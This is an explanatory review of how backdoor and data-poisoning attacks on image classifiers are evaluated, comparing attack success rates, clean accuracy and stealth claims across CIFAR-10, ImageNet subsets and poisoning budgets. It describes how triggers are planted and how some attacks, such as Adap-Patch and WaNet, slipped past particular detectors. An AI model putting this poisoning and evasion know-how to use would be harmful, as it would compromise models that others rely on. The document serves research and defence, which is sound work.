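# Evaluating Backdoor Attacks on Image Benchmarks: Attack Success, Clean Accuracy and Claims of Stealth

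## What a backdoor attack is and what an evaluation must show

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier give the output the attacker wants when a picture contains a trigger, which is a pattern or distortion the attacker picked. On ordinary pictures, the classifier behaves like any other model trained for the same task. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, usually reporting how often the trigger works and how accurate the model remains on ordinary pictures. Many also call their backdoor stealthy, meaning hard to find, which requires a different kind of evidence.

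### A patch on 300 pictures

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and automobile. A neural network learns from 50,000 of them, the training set, by adjusting its internal numbers (weights) until its answers match the labels. Researchers use the other 10,000, the test set, to measure accuracy on pictures not used in training.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran a plain version of the attack on this collection. They put a small patch of pixels on 300 training images, labelled them all "airplane" (class 0), and trained a modest image-recognition network (ResNet-20) on the whole set in the usual way. The network classified every test image with the patch as an airplane. It classified 91.8% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 92.0% for the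 same kind of network trained on clean data, a difference of 20 images in a test set of 10,000. The figures are averages over three training runs.

The network learns the backdoor because the patch alone predicts the label in the 300 images, so it can fit them without using anything else in them. Qi and colleagues describe this as a shortcut. The network learns the ordinary task from the other 49,700 images, which contain no counterexamples to the shortcut because none of them has the patch.

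In this example, the attacker wants the model to classify triggered images as airplanes, so airplane is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has altered, here 300 of 50,000 images, or 0.6%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images, normally from outside the target class, that the model assigns to the target class, here 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly, here 91.8%. Some papers also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a public test suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences, note that ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%, so an ASR of 100% means a robust accuracy of zero.

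The 300 images have wrong labels, which makes this a dirty-label attack. A frog with a patch on it is labeled as an airplane, and a person who looked through the training set might notice. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep their correct labels, so comparing labels with pictures does not reveal the attack.

Attacks with the same name can produce different results. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an ASR of 95.03% and a clean accuracy of 91.32% for the same kind of patch attack on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training set poisoned. The success rate was lower than in the 300-image case, despite roughly seventeen times as much poison. The network and training recipe also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra poison lowered the success rate. Wu and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 93.65% for the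 network used in the 2024 experiment, a PreAct-ResNet18, after normal training. The backdoor therefore seems to have lowered clean accuracy by about two points there and by almost nothing in the 300-image case.

### Poisoned data or a finished model

A threat model specifies what the attacker and the defender can each do. In data poisoning, as in the CIFAR-10 case, the attacker supplies only some of the training images, and the victim chooses and trains the network. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker controls the training or edits the weights directly, then hands over a finished model. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) list another route, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into the training software.

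The defences relevant to a stealth claim depend on whether the attacker poisons the training data or supplies a finished model. A victim of data poisoning has the altered images and can search for them. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only the model and perhaps a few clean images. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which presents an attack that slightly warps images, assumes the attacker has total control over training, so its main tests exclude defences that clean the training data.

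An attack can also perform differently when moved from one threat model to the other. When Qi and colleagues tried WaNet as a pure data-poisoning attack, they had to alter 2% of the training set to get a worthwhile success rate, compared with 0.3% (150 mislabelled images per attack) in their main experiments.

### Where the two numbers come from

Abad and colleagues credit two papers from 2017 with the first backdoor attacks. Both papers reported a pair of results that became standard in later work. Neither used CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which many later papers draw subsets.

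*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer checks the returned model on a private set of images and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. The attacker therefore needs a model that passes this check but misbehaves when the trigger appears. Clean accuracy measures the first goal, and attack success measures the second.

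Gu and colleagues first tested MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels as the trigger. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network. They measured error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error meant a successful attack, and it never exceeded 0.09%. They then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, average clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained network, and the model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Finally, they retrained the US model on Swedish signs. This attack had no target class, so they judged it by how far the trigger reduced accuracy, which fell from 74.9% to 61.6%.

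Wu and colleagues classify BadNets as data poisoning, which fits how later papers use it. In the original paper, Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker who could change the training procedure arbitrarily, and for some of the digit attacks they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn properly.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the blended-image attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They studied face recognition, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Their attacker can add a few training images but knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. They reported "attack success rate" alongside "standard test accuracy", their term for clean accuracy. In one experiment, they added 115 training images with a random pattern faintly mixed in. The attack succeeded on 97.43% of triggered images, and standard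 test accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poison. Their success rate was stricter than the usual one today, because an answer counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85.

Chen and colleagues also reported the success rate with a wrong key, meaning how often a different pattern makes the model predict the target class. It was 0% throughout. This third measure has mostly disappeared from standard reporting, and none of the five measures in BackdoorBench corresponds to it. The omission matters because a high ASR alone doesn't show whether a model responds to one trigger or assigns any unusual image to the target class. Nguyen and Tran run a similar check by distorting CIFAR-10 test images with random warps in place of the real trigger, and their model still classifies 93.55% of them correctly.

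BadNets is still routinely used as a baseline. *TARE* (2026), a study of the downsides of defences, trains a network on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger at a 5% poisoning rate and compares it with an otherwise identical network trained without poisoned data.

### The attacks in brief

Later attacks changed the trigger, what the attacker can do, or both. The table covers those that appear again in later sections. It draws on the classification by Wu and colleagues and on *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares twelve earlier attacks with its own attack, Grond.

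| Attack | What characterises it | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | The same small patch on every triggered picture | Training images (in the 2017 paper, a finished model) |
| Blended, or Blend | A second image mixed faintly into the whole picture | Training images |
| Input-Aware, or IAD | A different trigger for each picture | A finished model |
| WaNet | A slight, smooth warping of the picture | A finished model |
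| BppAttack, or Bpp | A small reduction in the range of colour values | A finished model |
| Narcissus | Faint noise on correctly labelled pictures of the target class | Training images |
| Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend | Patch and blended attacks redesigned so that poisoned images blend in with clean ones inside the model | Training images |
| DFST | A trigger tied to the model's internal features, with no fixed patch | A finished model |
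| DFBA | Direct edits to the weights, with no training data and no retraining | A finished model |
| Grond | A faint trigger, plus training that spreads the backdoor thinly through the weights | A finished model |

### Three claims, two numbers

A typical attack paper claims that the trigger works, that the model keeps its ordinary performance, and that the backdoor is hard to find.

ASR provides evidence on the first claim, and clean accuracy provides evidence on the second when compared with the accuracy of a similar model without a backdoor. For example, 91.8% is hard to interpret without knowing that clean training gives 92.0%. The third claim can't be judged from a single number, so the evidence comes from people who inspect the images, from detectors (methods that flag poisoned images, backdoored models or triggered inputs), and from attempts to remove the backdoor.

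Clean accuracy is evidence of stealth only in a limited sense. A customer who only measures accuracy on ordinary pictures will not find a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged. Gu and colleagues warn that validation testing is therefore not sufficient to detect their attack, and some authors call an attack stealthy on this ground alone. But clean accuracy and ASR are both computed only from the model's output labels. A defender can also inspect the training images, the features inside the network and the weights, and a backdoor may be obvious in any of them. ASR is even less useful to a defender than clean accuracy, because nobody can compute it without already having the trigger.

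Qi and colleagues compared BadNets with their own attack, Adap-Patch, using 150 mislabelled images for each. The attacks had similar results on the two usual measures. Clean accuracy was 91.5% for both, and ASR was 99.9% for BadNets and 97.5% for Adap-Patch. They then ran four detectors that search a training set for poisoned images. Against BadNets, each detector found between 98% and 100% of the mislabelled images. Against Adap-Patch, one found 10% and the other three found none.

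Most of the difference in detection seems to come from Adap-Patch's concealment measures rather than from its use of different patches. Qi and colleagues checked this by running an attack with the same patches but without those measures. Its ASR was 100% and its clean accuracy 91.5%. Three of the four detectors now found between 63% and 95% of the poisoned images, while the fourth still found none. Readers cannot infer the concealment from either ASR or clean accuracy.

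Even then, Adap-Patch is hard to find only for that family of detectors. Qi and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and trains the model to ignore it. This cut Adap-Patch's ASR to 2.2%, about as low as it cut that of BadNets.

WaNet had a different outcome against the same defence, Neural Cleanse. Nguyen and Tran first trained a version with clean accuracy and attack success similar to those of the final one, and Neural Cleanse detected it. After they added a step to the training, the final version passed, with 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% attack success on CIFAR-10. They concluded that no existing algorithm could recognise or mitigate the backdoor, but they had tested only a handful of defences, and the claim could only cover those available in 2021. When Xu and colleagues applied four pruning methods, which disable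 neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, WaNet's ASR dropped from 99.37% to an average of 2.59%.

In the same experiment, clean accuracy and attack success rate before any defence were poor predictors of success after pruning. Before any defence, the twelve earlier attacks had clean accuracies between 89% and 95% on CIFAR-10 and success rates between 90% and 100%. After pruning, the average success rate ranged from 0.8% for Input-Aware to 84.5% for Narcissus, although those two attacks had started less than three points apart.

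## Choosing the image dataset

Most of the results described so far come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 5,000 training images per class, and very small images. All three properties affect how well a backdoor works. An attack that succeeds almost every time on CIFAR-10 can fail almost every time on another dataset at the same poisoning rate.

### The common datasets

Four other datasets appear regularly in attack papers. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but has 100 classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet takes 200 classes from ImageNet and shrinks the images.

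The accuracies in the table come from Wu and colleagues, who trained four networks on clean versions of every dataset here except ImageNet-1K. PreAct-ResNet18 is a fairly small convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a larger transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and relates them to one another.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Size in pixels | PreAct-ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 |
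|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 32 × 32 | 93.65% | 96.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 32 × 32 | 70.97% | 84.59% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | Uneven, about 900 on average | Varies, usually resized to 32 × 32 | 98.11% | 98.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 64 × 64 | 57.81% | 76.98% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | Over 1.2 million | About 1,300 | Varies, usually resized to 224 × 224 | – | – |

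(Wu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 at 64 × 64. The original pictures are 32 × 32, so they either enlarged them or made a slip.)

A clean accuracy of 58% would be alarming on CIFAR-10 but is normal for PreAct-ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy also depends on the network. Across the four networks tested on Tiny ImageNet, it ranged from 44.94% for VGG19-BN, an older convolutional design, to 76.98% for ViT-B/16.

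Some researchers also start from a network already trained on ImageNet. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) does this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Because Tiny ImageNet's images come from ImageNet, the network has an advantage on that dataset, and its accuracy there isn't comparable with that of a network trained from scratch.

### What "ImageNet" refers to

One pass through ImageNet-1K at 224 × 224 processes over a thousand times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore often use a subset of ImageNet, and these subsets have little in common.

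Xu, Liu and colleagues created ImageNet200 in the paper that introduced Grond. They picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and kept 1,300 training images per class at 224 × 224 pixels. Tiny ImageNet also has 200 classes, but with 500 smaller training images in each. Most of the backdoored ResNet18 networks on ImageNet200 had a clean accuracy between 80% and 82%, more than 20 percentage points above what a similar network normally reaches on Tiny ImageNet.

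Imagenette is smaller still, with ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, an October 2026 comparison of ten attacks, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues cropped Imagenette's images and shrank them to 80 × 80, which is closer to Tiny ImageNet's resolution than to the one usually used for ImageNet.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) may have the least informative dataset label. They report success rates above 91% for one version of their attack on "TinyImageNet", which they describe as a "real and large dataset". They state in the setup section that they used ten randomly chosen classes. At 500 training pictures per class, that is 5,000 in total, a tenth of the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

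The same attack can have very different success rates on different ImageNet subsets. With ResNet18 and 5% of the training set poisoned, Bpp had a success rate of 92.7% on ImageNet200 in the experiments by Xu, Liu and colleagues. Tajalli and colleagues measured 98.4% on Tiny ImageNet and 73.6% on Imagenette. BadNets reached 91.0% on ImageNet200 and 100% on the other two. Bpp therefore looks slightly better than BadNets on ImageNet200 but 26 points worse on Imagenette. The classes, number of images, resolution and training schedule all differ, so nobody can tell from these numbers which difference caused the gap.

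### How class size limits clean-label attacks

A clean-label attacker can only alter pictures that already belong to the target class, since the labels stay correct. If a dataset has *K* classes of equal size, the target class makes up 1/*K* of the training set, so the poisoning rate can't exceed 1/*K*.

- CIFAR-10: 5,000 of 50,000 pictures, or 10%
- CIFAR-100: 500 of 50,000, or 1%
- Tiny ImageNet: 500 of 100,000, or 0.5%
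- ImageNet-1K: about 1,300 of over 1.2 million, or about 0.1%

At these limits the attacker has altered every picture of the target class. GTSRB has classes of different sizes, so its limit depends on the target class. Dirty-label attacks have no such limit, because the attacker can take pictures from any class and relabel them.

A clean-label attack can therefore use a poisoning rate of 5%, the default in many comparisons, on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet-1K. Tajalli and colleagues used 5% for their two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and Grond, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but had to lower it to 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

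Those lower rates alter a larger share of the target class than the 5% rate does, even though they sound more discreet. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 pictures, half of the class. On CIFAR-100, 0.7% is 350 of 500, and on Tiny ImageNet, 0.4% is 400 of 500, which leaves only 100 unaltered. Xu, Liu and colleagues report a rate of 0.25% for Grond on ImageNet200, where the target was "stingray". That is 650 of the 1,300 stingray pictures. A handful of those pictures would almost certainly include some altered ones, though someone checking them might not notice. For clean-label attacks, the share of the target class seems at least as useful to report as the share of the whole dataset.

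### Patch size and image size

A 3 × 3 pixel trigger covers 0.88% of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.22% of a Tiny ImageNet image and 0.018% of a 224 × 224 image, about a fiftieth of its share on CIFAR-10. The same trigger is therefore less conspicuous in a larger image, and it may also be harder for a network to detect.

Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues show the effect on DFBA, whose patch has a fixed size. The total change to the pixel values was nearly identical on all four of their datasets, but the average squared change per pixel, a common measure of how visible a trigger is, fell from 0.0029 on CIFAR-10 to 0.00075 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.00049 on Imagenette. By that measure, DFBA is about six times stealthier on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, purely because the images are bigger.

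Their BadNets patch seems to have grown with the image instead. Its total change rose more than fivefold from CIFAR-10 to Imagenette, while the average squared change stayed almost the same. So two patch attacks in one study followed different scaling rules, which a reader would need to know when comparing their visibility across datasets.

Xu, Liu and colleagues list only one patch size for BadNets, 3 × 3 pixels. The attack's success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, whose images are 32 × 32, and 91.0% on ImageNet200. The patch covers a smaller share of each ImageNet200 image, which may partly explain the lower rate, but ImageNet200 also has more classes, and the networks were trained on it for half as many epochs.

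### Ten attacks on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues designed their study to measure the traces that backdoors leave in images, features and weights (covered in a later section). This required them to train each attack under a common protocol, so their results also allow an unusually direct comparison between datasets.

Their ten attacks are the ones in the previous section's table, except Input-Aware. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, and the target class was always the first in the dataset's numbering.

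The study covers two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and one transformer, ViT-Small. Only ResNet18 has results for all ten attacks, and the study compares success rates across all three networks only on CIFAR-10. All the networks were trained from scratch. Without poisoned training data, ResNet18 reached an accuracy of 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 73.3% on CIFAR-100, 59.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 87.7% on Imagenette. ViT-Small reached only 80.6% on CIFAR-10, probably because transformers tend to need more than 50,000 small images.

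The next table gives the attack success rates for ResNet18, in percent. The first number in each cell is for the higher poisoning rate, normally 5%, and the second is for the lower rate, normally 0.3%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 94.0 | 100 / 86.7 |
| Blend | 99.8 / 94.8 | 99.7 / 88.6 | 99.4 / 84.2 | 98.9 / 73.5 |
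| WaNet | 98.5 / 95.3 (at 2%) | 99.8 / 91.7 | 99.9 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 61.0 |
| Bpp | 99.8 / 69.5 (at 2%) | 99.9 / 88.0 | 98.4 / 4.7 | 73.6 / 1.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 / 92.2 | 66.7 / 3.0 | 41.6 / 0.3 | 20.2 / 0.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9 / 87.9 | 90.6 / 82.0 | 96.4 / 81.6 | 94.9 / 54.4 |
| DFST | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.5 / 99.7 |
| Narcissus | 100 / 98.9 | 70.9 (at 0.7%) / 33.1 | 98.8 (at 0.4%) / 99.0 | 86.1 / 13.6 |
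| Grond | 92.9 / 76.6 | 58.7 (at 0.7%) / 43.5 | 76.3 (at 0.4%) / 74.3 | 60.2 / 1.8 |
| DFBA (no poisoned data) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tajalli and colleagues mark attack success rates below 60% as weak. At the lower poisoning rate, none of the nine poisoning attacks falls below 60% on CIFAR-10, but three do on CIFAR-100, two on Tiny ImageNet and five on Imagenette. This comparison slightly favors CIFAR-10, because WaNet and Bpp used a 2% poisoning rate there instead of 0.3%.

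Adap-Patch has the steepest drop, from 92.2% on CIFAR-10 to 3.0% or less on the other three datasets. The comparison with CIFAR-100 is the most informative. Both CIFAR datasets have the same number of images at the same size, and the attacker poisoned 150 images in each, so neither resolution nor the amount of poison can explain the failure on CIFAR-100. The cause is presumably that CIFAR-100 has more classes, or that each class has a tenth as many images.

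Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. Tajalli and colleagues trained Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 another 14 times at 0.3%, using three target classes in all, and the success rate never fell below 71.5%.

At a 5% poisoning rate the order reverses, and Adap-Patch does worse on CIFAR-10 (30.1%) than on CIFAR-100 (66.7%). A researcher who tuned the rate on CIFAR-10 would choose 0.3%, and the attack would fail on the other three datasets.

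Narcissus's results are harder to interpret. Its success rates at 0.3% were 98.9%, 33.1%, 99.0% and 13.6%, so it worked on Tiny ImageNet, which has the most classes, and failed on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. Two differences in the set-up probably matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise in the training pictures changed pixel values by up to 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.063 on the other datasets. Also, 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet is 300 pictures, or 60% of the target class, while 0.3% of CIFAR-100 is 150 pictures, or 30%. The result on Tiny ImageNet therefore isn't good evidence that Narcissus works well with many classes.

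At a 0.3% poisoning rate, the attacker gets 150 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10 but only about 40 on Imagenette. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so a ten-class subset has at most roughly 13,000. Even BadNets, the simplest attack, lost 13 points. Some of the low scores in the last column may reflect the shortage of poisoned examples more than any effect of larger photographs.

DFST stays above 99% and DFBA stays at 100% on every dataset. Control over training doesn't guarantee this stability, since the attacker also controls training in Bpp and Grond, and both still collapse on Imagenette. DFST alters pictures more heavily than most of the other attacks, which may make its trigger easier to learn. In DFBA, the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, so the network doesn't have to learn it from poisoned pictures.

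### The case for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 remains a common default. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), for example, presents an attack that poisons 0.01% of the training set, which is five pictures on CIFAR-10. Unless it states otherwise, its experiments use CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as further tests. (A later section looks at how many papers use each dataset.)

If a new attack is tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, researchers can compare it, at least roughly, with years of earlier results. Small images also require less compute, so researchers can try more combinations of attack and defence. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 such combinations across four datasets, none with images larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Most university groups would not have the compute to do the same on ImageNet-1K.

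When training takes little compute, experiments can also be repeated. Most papers report single figures, which can hide large differences between runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. At 5% poisoning, the success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, while for BadNets, Blend and Bpp it varied by less than half a point. If WaNet is run only once per dataset, a 30-point difference between datasets could be due to the seed alone. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports averages over ten clean models and ten attacked models for each attack, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Its table for eight ordinary single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 therefore required 90 trained networks.

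The main argument against relying on CIFAR-10 is that it can make weak attacks look strong. Papers can hide this further by leaving out attacks that fail on other datasets. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, tested a removal method against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 but only nine on GTSRB and eight on CIFAR-100. They explain that some attacks were not designed for the other datasets and that some had success rates below 10%. This is reasonable in a paper about removal, since there is little point in removing a backdoor that doesn't work. But the average success rate before removal was 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.0% on CIFAR-100, and because the second average leaves out four of the twelve attacks, comparing the two gives the misleading impression that attacks transfer well.

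An attack can also keep working in a sense while leaving the model too inaccurate for anyone to accept. Min and colleagues include an attack called Blind, in which the attacker tampers with the training code. The attacked model's clean accuracy was 83.3% on CIFAR-10, which is poor but still shows a working classifier. It fell to 43.9% on CIFAR-100 and 2.0% on Tiny ImageNet, where random guessing would give 0.5%.

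Small datasets can also make defences look more effective than they are. Wu and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets, and they recommend testing on larger datasets.

CIFAR-10 is a sensible dataset for studying variation between runs or comparing many methods, but success on it is weak evidence that an attack works in general. CIFAR-100 would be a practical second test. One pass through it takes about as much compute as one through CIFAR-10, and in the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues it was enough to expose the weakness of Adap-Patch, Narcissus and Grond at low poisoning rates. It wouldn't reveal problems that only appear with larger images.

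### Recent tests on full ImageNet-1K

A few recent attack papers use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K for 90 epochs at 224 × 224 pixels. Their attack is more ambitious than most because it has a separate faint trigger for every class, so the attacker can choose any of the 1,000 as the target when using the model.

The number of classes makes this difficult. Lin and colleagues note that an ordinary attack needs hundreds of poisoned pictures for one target. Even 120 for each of 1,000 targets would come to 120,000 pictures, around a tenth of the training set. They reduce the number by designing the triggers together, so that similar classes have related triggers and poisoned pictures for one class also help the attack on others. They report success rates of up to 91.3%, averaged over the target classes, with poisoning rates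 as low as 0.16%, or roughly 2,000 pictures (two per class).

The result shows that a large dataset does not by itself protect against attacks with low poisoning rates. However, the attacker designs the triggers using a ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet-1K. Such a model is easy to download for this dataset but might not exist for a private one. Lin and colleagues also compared their attack mainly with just one earlier attack of this kind.

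In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their attack on ImageNet-1K, the other four datasets in the first table, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attacker changes only the labels of the training pictures. The trigger is a feature that some pictures already have, such as a certain background colour. They report attack success rates of at least 90% on all six datasets, with clean accuracy falling by no more than one point.

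For comparison, Xu, Yang and their co-authors ran earlier label-only attacks, which worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lowered clean accuracy by more than five points, and failed on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Researchers proposing a new attack have little incentive to get the best results from competing ones, so the earlier attacks might do better on these datasets than the comparison suggests. But they also failed on MNIST, which is an easier classification task than CIFAR-10. Xu, Yang and their co-authors suggest that plain grey digits offer too few natural features to serve as a trigger. If so, testing an attack only on harder datasets isn't enough, because an easy dataset may lack image features that the attack needs.

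## Training the poisoned model and setting the attacker's budget

After choosing a dataset, a researcher sets the attacker's budget, meaning how many training images the attacker may alter and by how much. The researcher also picks the target class, the images to alter, the network, the training procedure and the number of repeat runs. Several of these choices can change an attack's success rate by 50 percentage points or more, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper states them.

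### One test for attacks from different papers

In an early demonstration, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) took attacks that different papers had tested in different ways and reproduced each one in roughly its original setting. They then changed the conditions one at a time and finally put all the attacks through the same test.

Two of the attacks were backdoors, and both keep the correct labels. The Clean-Label Backdoor (CLBD) slightly distorts training pictures of the target class and adds a small patch to them. The Hidden Trigger Backdoor (HTBD) adds the patch only when the attacker uses the model. For training, it adjusts pictures without the patch so that the network represents them much like pictures with it. The other attacks had no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one specific picture.

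In each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the classes, one test image and the training images at random, trained a classifier, and checked whether it put the test image in the attacker's class. Their success rate is the share of 100 such trials that succeeded. The usual ASR instead comes from running thousands of triggered test images through one trained network.

A success rate measured over only a few trials is imprecise. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent trials, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a true rate of 69%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points for ten trials, the number used in the original HTBD paper's CIFAR-10 test, and 4.6 points for 100.

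Choosing class pairs at random prevents a researcher from picking an unusually easy one. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success depends heavily on the pair, but their evidence is weak. For two of the attacks without triggers, they compared success rates on the original paper's fixed pair with those on random pairs, and found 80% against 92% for one attack and 83% against 88% for the other. The five-point gap is no larger than its standard error.

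In their original settings, CLBD succeeded in 86% of trials and HTBD in 69%. In the common test, with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the rates were 1% and 2.67%. HTBD's 2.67% is printed as the average of three results, but those results (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.67%, so one of the printed figures must be wrong. A clean network with 95% accuracy assigns a picture to any given wrong class about 0.6% of the time. CLBD's 1% is therefore close to the rate expected with no attack, and HTBD's rate is not far above it.

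| | CLBD, original | CLBD, common test | HTBD, original | HTBD, common test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training images | 500 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Patch size in pixels | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 | 5 × 5 |
| Network | Narrow ResNet | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2, VGG11 | Modified AlexNet | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2, VGG11 |
| Training | From scratch, no augmentation | From scratch, with augmentation | Last layer only, no augmentation | From scratch, with augmentation |
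| Success rate | 86% | 1% | 69% | 2.67% |

All the changes made the attacker's task harder except the enlargement of CLBD's patch from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 pixels, which should have helped the attack. HTBD had a harder test in every row. Its inventors designed it for fine-tuning, in which the victim retrains part of an already trained network, so its failure in training from scratch is weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use. In a separate fine-tuning test, with 25 altered images among 2,500, it succeeded in 10% of trials.

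### The effect of each change

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the original settings one condition at a time, which gives a better idea of what caused the drop. In the table, augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a standard way to improve accuracy, and normalisation means rescaling the colour values.

| Change to the original setting | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|
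| None | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 80% | 18% |
| Largest colour change cut to 8 | 10% | 59% |
| Network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 2% | 25% |
| 3 × 3 patch | 86% | 20% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 100% | 69% |
| Patch pattern taken from the other attack | 2% | 51% |

(The appendix seems to use both 69% and 59% as HTBD's starting point, so differences of around ten points in that column are unreliable.)

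The training recipe alone is enough to explain CLBD's collapse, and the tighter limit on colour changes alone is almost enough. The choice of network made little difference to CLBD, but HTBD was much more sensitive to it, losing 51 points on ResNet-18. HTBD also lost 58 points with augmentation. Flips and crops may hurt CLBD so much because they can move a patch or cut part of it off, but that can't fully explain the effect of augmentation, because HTBD's training images contain no patch.

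HTBD's success rate more than tripled when the patch grew from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 pixels. CLBD had less room to improve. In the last row, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave CLBD the pattern from HTBD's patch, shrunk to the usual 3 × 3 pixels, and its success rate fell from 86% to 2%. A paper that reports only the size of its patch therefore omits the pattern, which can determine whether the attack works.

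BadNets is less fragile, at least at a high poisoning rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, varied the size of its patch on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned. ASR was 64.6% with a single pixel, 90.2% with a 2 × 2 patch, 95.0% with 3 × 3 and 97.9% with 5 × 5.

### Why a percentage does not define a budget

A poisoning rate of 1% means 5 altered images in a training set of 500, or 500 in a training set of 50,000. If only the percentage mattered, an attack would work equally well in both cases.

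Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by growing the training set from 500 images to the full 50,000 of CIFAR-10, with 1% altered throughout.

| Altered images / training images | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 9.8% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 4.0% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 68% | 62% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 92% | 53% |

CLBD hardly worked below 300 altered images and then improved very quickly, while HTBD made most of its gains by 50. One of the attacks without a trigger instead fell from 100% on the smallest training set to 26% on the largest. A single formula can't correct for dataset size, because the direction of the effect differs between attacks. HTBD is 52 points ahead of CLBD in the third row and 39 points behind in the last.

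However, the CLBD column doesn't isolate the effect of the number of altered images, because the victim trains from scratch and a network trained on very few images performs poorly overall. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached only 59.7% clean accuracy. CLBD may fail on small training sets partly because the network has learned so little.

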